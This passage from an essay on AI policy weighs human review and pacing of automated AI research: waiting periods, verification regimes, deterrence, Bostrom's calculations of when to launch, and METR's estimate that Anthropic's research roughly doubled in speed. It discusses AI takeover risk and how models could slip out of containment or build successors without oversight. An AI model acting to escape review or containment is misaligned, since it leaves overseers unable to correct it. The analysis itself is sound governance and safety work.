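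Drexler also considers strategies that must allow for sudden events. People can deliberate slowly over such a strategy even if it must be carried out quickly. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could make "a quick, gut choice" from a menu of good options. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, because giving AI control of ever more important decisions would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits.

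The decision to train the next generation looks strategic by most of these criteria, because the stakes are high and people disagree about how to weigh capability against safety. During an explosion, though, the decision would also be urgent and frequent. A laboratory that builds a generation every week would face it up to 52 times a year, and would lose part of its lead each time it waited. Good advice does not prevent this loss if a rival keeps advancing while a person reads it.

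Drexler's solutions could remove most of the delay, but they would change what people do. A committee could approve a plan for the next 20 generations and list the conditions under which training must stop. Research would then run at full speed, and people would still set its aims, but nobody would have looked at the nineteenth model before it helped build the twentieth. Gut choices would keep a person involved at every step and take only minutes, but that is too little time to examine a new model with much care.

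Drexler may also be right that leaders will keep their authority without this slowing anything down. Competition affects what people decide as well as who decides, so an executive who fears a rival could keep the right to veto every new model and never use it.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

A new version of Anthropic's safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the competition argument predicts, and it follows the same reasoning as the calculation above, in which a company can give up time for caution only if it has a lead.

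Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their most advanced work later that year, mostly for days or weeks. OpenAI's two-week suspension in August, for example, was less than a third as long as the median time a leader spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. Competition evidently did not rule out every delay, even with close rivals. But the companies stopped because something had gone wrong, which is easier to justify to investors and staff than waiting before every generation as a precaution.

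In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. The letter left open when anyone should use these tools to slow down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, one of Chan's co-authors, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine. The signatories were inside the race, and they were asking a government to change the game's payoffs because no single company could.

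Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make the models safer. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents.

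Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic committed to take immediately and on its own was admitting the evaluators. That step makes restraint easier to verify but does not itself slow research much. Amodei's proposed limits on speed depend on companies acting together, and he noted that some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.

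The replies differed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports support from Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that his own company had delayed a model when it had safety concerns.

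President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. This belief makes the race hardest to escape, because it leaves no later round in which restraint could be rewarded. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted a slowdown that kept the American lead and backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

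Two agreements followed at the end of September, but neither limits the speed of AI development. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Reuters reported that the two governments planned another exchange by November. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would begin to give the two governments what players in a prisoner's dilemma lack, which is a way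 to make an agreement and check that the other side is keeping it.

By the end of November, the discussion had moved from whether to slow down to specific rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic had begun working with its outside evaluators and promised to try a short version of the speed limit on itself.

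Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the same practice. He calls this a race to the top. OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators after Anthropic did is consistent with this. But Amodei concedes that a company has more influence if it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the better practices make up for the race to superintelligence.

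### A waiting period for everyone

Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Such a rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of human review. At present, a company that spends two weeks reviewing a model loses two weeks to any rival that skips the review. If every company had to wait 60 days, even a review of nearly two months would add no delay. People could examine each model before it helped build the next one, without competitive pressure to hurry.

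A strict 90-day waiting period would allow about four model generations a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day period would allow about six. If every generation doubled capability, progress would be four to six times as fast as one doubling a year, still below the tenfold pace of an explosion. Like an approval rule, the waiting period would limit the pace only if it also covered small updates.

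Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect with a more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The rule would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day period, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it throughout the acceleration. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these are all medians of very wide distributions.

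If the estimates are roughly right, the United States could observe Amodei's waiting period and stay ahead even if China ignored it. A delay of two months is well within an American lead of four to eight months. A delay of up to five months could use up a four-month lead, although slower American progress would also leave China with less to copy. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, because he expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, which is longer than any existing national lead.

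### Other ways to slow down together

The main difficulty with any agreement to limit AI progress is checking that the parties comply. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare verification tools before they need them, since pressure to race would otherwise tempt companies and states to cheat. The AI Futures Project describes several such agreements, which differ mainly in what an inspector would have to measure.

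The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. They would keep earning money but have no computing power left to train new models. A less drastic rule would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of anything they counted as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the work and share the benefits with all its competitors.

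Another option, similar to a much longer waiting period, is to let companies use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would often have access to a model before companies used it to speed up research. The rule would also have the most effect if progress became very fast, so people who doubt that an explosion will happen would have less reason to oppose it.

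The AI Futures Project's preferred regime would limit risk instead of speed. Independent assessors with broad access to each company would estimate the risk of its plans, and the government would require that risk to stay below a threshold. To reward good safety work, the regime would let a company with strong evidence of safety move faster. As an illustration, the project supposes that an unrestrained acceleration would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could cut this to 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread across three companies and 17 months, a 40% risk averages about 1% per company per month. The project calls that threshold enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

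Under the assumptions in that example, the United States could not reduce the risk much further by waiting, because China, which is outside the agreement, would catch up. The project estimates that domestic rules could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay it until 2040. The project recommends this course, and Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its advice as slowing everything down until the world is ready. A reader commenting on the project's announcement pointed out that the plan needs political leaders to accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence. Trump's remark suggests that a leader can accept this and conclude that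 his country should race harder.

If countries keep adding chips during a long agreement but don't use them for research, anyone who breaks the agreement could make very rapid progress with the unused computing power. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that states should be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement collapses. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden data centres and guard against governments tampering with the monitoring equipment, which is much harder than supervising a few companies under one country's laws.

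### Deterrence without an agreement

States might restrain each other even if they cannot agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could disrupt its training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the major powers' position.

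In the game, such a threat makes going ahead alone less attractive, because the leader may lose the prize before using it. The threat doesn't require rivals to trust each other, but they would have to notice the attempt in time. A software explosion could take place on chips a company already owns, in buildings that look the same from outside, so a rival might find out only when the leader was far ahead. A state might also wrongly believe that its rival had begun an explosion, attack a data centre and start a war.

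Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could encourage pre-emptive action. They recommend that governments clarify whether and how they would deter others from expanding automated research, share information about incidents, and agree on early-warning signs. A threat is less likely to lead to an accidental war if both sides know which actions would trigger a response. Deterrence could therefore keep states from dropping human approval steps to win a race, but only if rivals can distinguish an approved, gradual increase in research from the start of an intelligence explosion.

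### Who would control the slowdown

Any authority that can slow AI research can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that restrains every company except one it favours. The favoured company could then gain an overwhelming lead under rules meant to prevent a race, and the government might use the resulting systems against its opponents. The only people still in the decision loop would be those the government had chosen.

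The type of rule affects how easily this could happen. A fixed limit on computing power applies to all frontier developers equally, and the AI Futures Project argues that violations would be relatively easy to prove. Risk assessments leave more room for abuse, because a biased assessor can present a political decision as a judgement about safety. The project prefers risk assessments in theory, but considers them the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

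Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use, but only through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary, secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers that the government make those judgements, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. Publishing the evidence behind each decision would make favouritism easier to detect, but some of it might help rivals build the same systems.

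## The view that delay costs too much in lost benefits

If more advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some patients died before the cures arrived. This would be true even if every company and country agreed to wait, so that nobody lost ground to a rival. On this view, every week that people spend deliberating has victims, and anyone who wants human approval steps has to show that they prevent more deaths than they cause.

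Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, perhaps including medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated the loss from postponing such benefits in two ways, with very different results.

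### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. Every century of delay would then mean about that many fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If advanced computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

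Despite these losses, Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a tiny part of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of ten million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million because galaxies last for billions of years. By the same arithmetic, a two-week review would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about four in 100 billion.

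The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Many philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an action is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so on this view extinction is bad mainly for those alive at the time. Bostrom argued that someone with this view should care more about speed. If new technology could keep living people alive for a very long time, that person would have to weigh the risk that people die of old age before it arrives against the risk that it kills everyone. He did not calculate this balance in 2003, and later writers mostly use his title phrase to mean the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

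### Counting people alive now

Bostrom (2026) attempts that calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper responds partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

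He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left on average. If p is the probability that AI kills everyone, building superintelligence gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, p would have to be below 33%.

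The 97% figure is striking, but it can't show whether a company should spend two weeks reviewing a model, because it compares immediate launch with no launch at all. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time in his basic model is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, k is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, he would launch immediately. Otherwise he would wait until another year of safety work no longer saves more life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. The online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these:

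| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short wait because the risk soon becomes small. The longest waits are favoured when the initial risk is high and safety progress is between these extremes.

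The results also depend on how people value future years. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If each extra year also matters less to someone who already has many, the best wait is 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still almost 18%. Someone could accept Bostrom's method and still object strongly to the chance of extinction it allows.

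### What a review has to achieve

A simpler calculation applies to a single review. Let d be the share of people who die during the delay, p₀ the chance that AI kills everyone without the delay, and p₁ the chance with it. Suppose that AI, if it does not kill everyone, prevents all other deaths as soon as it arrives. A delay then saves lives on balance if

(1 − d) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

The risk has to fall by more than d × (1 − p₁), which is close to d when the risk is small.

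The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections, gives about 63 million deaths a year, or 7.7 per thousand people. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives a similar rate for 2024, 7.64 per thousand.

A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 0.77 percentage points. A two-week review breaks even if it lowers that chance by about 0.03 points, which means one in every 3,400 such reviews would have to prevent a catastrophe that would have killed everyone. If each generation of AI needs its own review, the delays add up, and 26 of them postpone the benefits by a year. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5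 to 5 months. To break even, it would have to lower the risk by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

The break-even point moves a long way with the assumptions:

| What counts | Reduction in risk needed for a one-year delay | Reduction needed for a two-week review |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, if AI prevents all deaths | 0.77 points | 0.03 points |
| Living people, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.077 points | 0.003 points |
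| Remaining years, if each prevented death adds 15 years | 0.29 points | 0.011 points |
| Living people and those born in the next 1,000 years | 0.045 points | 0.002 points |
| All possible future people, as in *Astronomical Waste* | 0.0000001 points | 0.000000004 points |

The third row assumes that the average person loses 40 years to extinction, while someone saved from a present cause of death gains about 15, because they are usually older. If AI instead let everyone live for 1,400 years, a person who died waiting would lose about as much as a person killed by a failed launch, and the break-even value would return to roughly 0.77 points. The very long lives that produce Bostrom's 97% therefore make little difference to how long a review is justified.

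The fourth row assumes that births continue at about 132 million a year, the 2024 figure from Statistics Times. Even this modest future would contain 16 times as many people as are alive today. Someone who cares about those future people would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, even without believing that humans will settle other galaxies.

Bostrom's basic model also overstates the current death rate. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, more than three times the real share. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, immediate launch is better under his formula when the risk is below about 19%. With the real death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%. The correction matters less for waits of several decades, because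 people now alive would grow old in that time.

### Whose death rate matters

An average also hides the fact that people have conflicting interests in delay. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. For them, lowering the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make a year's delay worthwhile. A patient with a 50% chance of dying within the year would need a reduction of 50 percentage points if the remaining risk were close to zero. If the initial risk were only 20%, no amount of safety work could make the delay worthwhile for that patient.

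Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best date for everyone becomes earlier too. Bostrom rejects the objection that the young should have priority because a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life. He thinks this confuses old age with its present hardships, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

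The people who approve a launch may have interests of their own. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk. Bostrom describes the opposite danger, that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may find a reason to keep waiting, long after an earlier generation would have wanted to launch.

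### Cures that have to wait anyway

The break-even calculation assumes that AI prevents deaths as soon as it arrives, which is very unlikely. Researchers have to test each treatment on patients, and factories have to produce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Chan and colleagues add that experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even superhuman AI from speeding up technological progress much.

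Delaying a discovery can still do harm when a fixed wait follows it, because the delay adds to the wait. If every new drug needs eight years of trials after AI discovers it, discovering a drug a year later means that patients get it a year later.

Delaying a discovery does no harm if it would have had to wait anyway. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and existing AI systems already propose 1,000. A two-week review of a more capable model would then not delay any patient's treatment, unless that model would have proposed much better drugs or found a way to speed up the trials. The existing systems can also continue their medical work during the review. The benefit lost to the review is therefore the extra good the new model would have done in those two weeks, which may be much less than preventing every death in the world.

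Bostrom also cites the slowness of clinical trials, but he does so to argue that AI systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would probably not reduce death rates quickly, so many people would still die during a delay. Yet his models let the death rate fall to its new level at the moment of launch, which ignores the time that trials and manufacturing take. A fixed lag would not greatly change the best launch date, for the reason given above, but queues could greatly reduce the loss from waiting.

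Medical progress without superintelligence would also reduce the benefits lost to delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available immediately with an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If other medical advances had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom tests such advances only as a variation and never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal timeline, and that AI short of superintelligence might help achieve it.

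### A short review and an indefinite ban

The case against delay is strongest when the delay is an indefinite ban, because everyone now alive who could have benefited would eventually die, however well people used the first few years. A review before each new generation of AI would do much less harm, and Bostrom's own later models support a pause of this kind.

In those models, safety researchers make moderate progress until AGI exists. Once they can study the actual system, progress is much faster for a few months and then gradually slows. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If AGI were available today with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away by default, the best strategy in Bostrom's model, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to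 berth", would be to develop it almost immediately and then pause for those 1.3 years.

At this initial pace, two weeks of safety work would lower a 20% risk by about 0.9 points, roughly 30 times the reduction needed to justify a two-week review. Once the risk had fallen to 10% and was declining by only 2% a year, another two weeks would lower it by less than 0.01 points, too little to justify the delay. Whether a delay of a given length is worthwhile therefore depends on what people can still learn.

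The strategy works only if a dangerous system stays contained during the pause. Bostrom separates reaching AGI from deploying it and acknowledges that real development may have no single launch. But a system can affect the outside world before anyone releases it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so pausing only before public release could be too late. Racing to AGI could also leave researchers less prepared to control it.

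Waiting is also useless if nobody uses the time to reduce the risk. If a committee always approves a model after two weeks, its review saves no lives and the delay harms patients. Bostrom models safety tests that let people launch a promising system earlier and hold back a dangerous one. The tests help only if decision-makers act on the results. In one scenario, testing extends the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the risk rises from 15% to 17%.

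Time to think can matter even when nobody has a formal test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the history of the last century happens ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted about 13 days, roughly as long as the two-week review, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later thought that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

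A badly designed pause can do harm beyond delaying benefits. Bostrom warns that a pause called too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A temporary ban could become permanent, or require a powerful enforcement system that governments then misuse. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a long halt, AI might advance suddenly and more dangerously when the halt ended. These are better arguments against broad bans than against brief reviews. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up.

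### Where people disagree

In the LessWrong discussion of the 2026 paper, several critics objected to whose interests it counts and how. They argued that people alive today care about their children, humanity's future and living in a world they understand, which a sum of healthy life-years doesn't capture. One pointed out that in Bostrom's surgical analogy, a social planner decides when to operate without considering what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex moral position, not as correct all things considered. He added that people who love their parents have a reason to want an earlier launch, just as those who love their grandchildren may want a later one.

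People who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether a long delay is worthwhile because their moral views differ. Suppose that ten more years of safety work would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, and that about 8% of people now alive would die in the meantime. On average, 80% of people now alive would survive if the launch happened today, but only 78% would if it happened ten years later, so someone who counts only living people should prefer to launch now. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should prefer to wait, because the delay would raise the chance of it from 80% to 85%.

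The facts can matter just as much. If ten years of work lowered the risk from 20% to 5% instead, the later launch would save about 87% of people now alive, and both should wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He fears the race partly for his own sake, because he is 58 and worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that people alive today have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the online edition calls it only "plausible".

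They may also disagree about what a failed launch would be like. Some commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. The break-even figures count only extinction, so they understate the value of a review that could prevent such outcomes. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make an early launch less harmful.

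Whether one counts future people matters much less for a two-week review than for a ten-year delay. Even someone who counts only the living, and who expects AI to end deaths from all other causes at once, should support the review if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. Whether it lowers the risk that much depends on how often a new model would be catastrophic and how often reviewers would recognise the danger in time.

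## How much AI research has sped up with people still directing it

The faster AI research moves, the less time reviewers have to recognise a danger. For a long time, only frontier developers had the data to measure that speed. In August 2026, Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR access to many of its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, while people still directed the research.

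The reported doubling is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI research can accelerate before people leave the loop. But it is far short of the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues use to illustrate an intelligence explosion, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence for it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

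The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. The restrictions on publication mattered more, because Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

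Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This concern is reasonable if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions also meant that Anthropic chose which evidence about itself everyone else could see. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may welcome signs of rapid progress.

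METR's findings seem to have differed from what it hoped for or expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR says it would normally expect diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to hold progress back, unless some other input grew remarkably fast.

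After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They disagreed among themselves and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### What the index measures

METR's main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so two systems can be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic has not published exactly how its version differs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding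 and more tasks in which the system works as an agent.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At this rate, they rise almost as much in one year as they used to in two. The index measures the pace of research better than its effects, so the faster growth doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are twice as capable.

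The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) traces to the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Much of the case for acceleration therefore depends on systems that outsiders cannot test.

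The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these systems, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. If each helped build the next, a generation took one to two months. A two-week approval step would have lengthened each generation by roughly a quarter to a half, and the 60-day waiting period that Amodei proposes would have been longer than some of the generations.

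*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR offers two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

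METR also warns that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to verify. AI systems can practise such tasks millions of times during training, because a program can mark the results. They may improve much more slowly at tasks that need an experienced person's judgement, including parts of AI research. METR thinks the index could also understate progress, because its growth has sometimes been smaller than the gain in models' practical usefulness.

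Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI helping to build AI. When Epoch AI compared different curves on four measures of capability, three showed that progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People could have invented that technique and sped up progress just as much without AI's help. METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so those models can't explain the whole increase, but another new technique might have contributed to it.

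### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI. This doesn't establish that AI was responsible, because Anthropic might also have hired better researchers or found unusually good ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

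If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total speedup, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.24 times its old level, and with the higher figure of 3, to 2.6 times. These results treat the 80% as exact, although METR stresses that it is very uncertain.

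Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, rather than by working entirely on its own. In McCandlish's reading, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. People at Anthropic were therefore in the loop in the most demanding sense, because they still did part of the work. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

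In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It said the company's argument that the risk was low had not properly considered that research might accelerate substantially before AI could automate all of it. A company that watches only for full automation could miss a large change that happens while its researchers are still involved.

### Why staff report much larger gains

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, people using Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. If research as a whole had sped up 12-fold, an intelligence explosion would already be under way.

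METR treats the estimates as very weak evidence. They come from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort. People find it hard to estimate how long a week's work would have taken without tools they now use all day. They may also count ten quick analyses as ten times the output, although without AI they would have done only the one that mattered.

In a broader survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the speed estimates to exceed the value estimates, and suspected that even the value estimates were too high.

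Even accurate estimates would not give the speed of the company. By Amdahl's law, if 45% of research time goes to things that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, and people do the rest 12 times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

times as fast. With a sixfold gain instead of a 12-fold one, the result would be about 1.85. Employees could thus truthfully report that their productivity had doubled since the summer while the company as a whole sped up by less than a tenth. The 45% is chosen to match METR's estimate, so the calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

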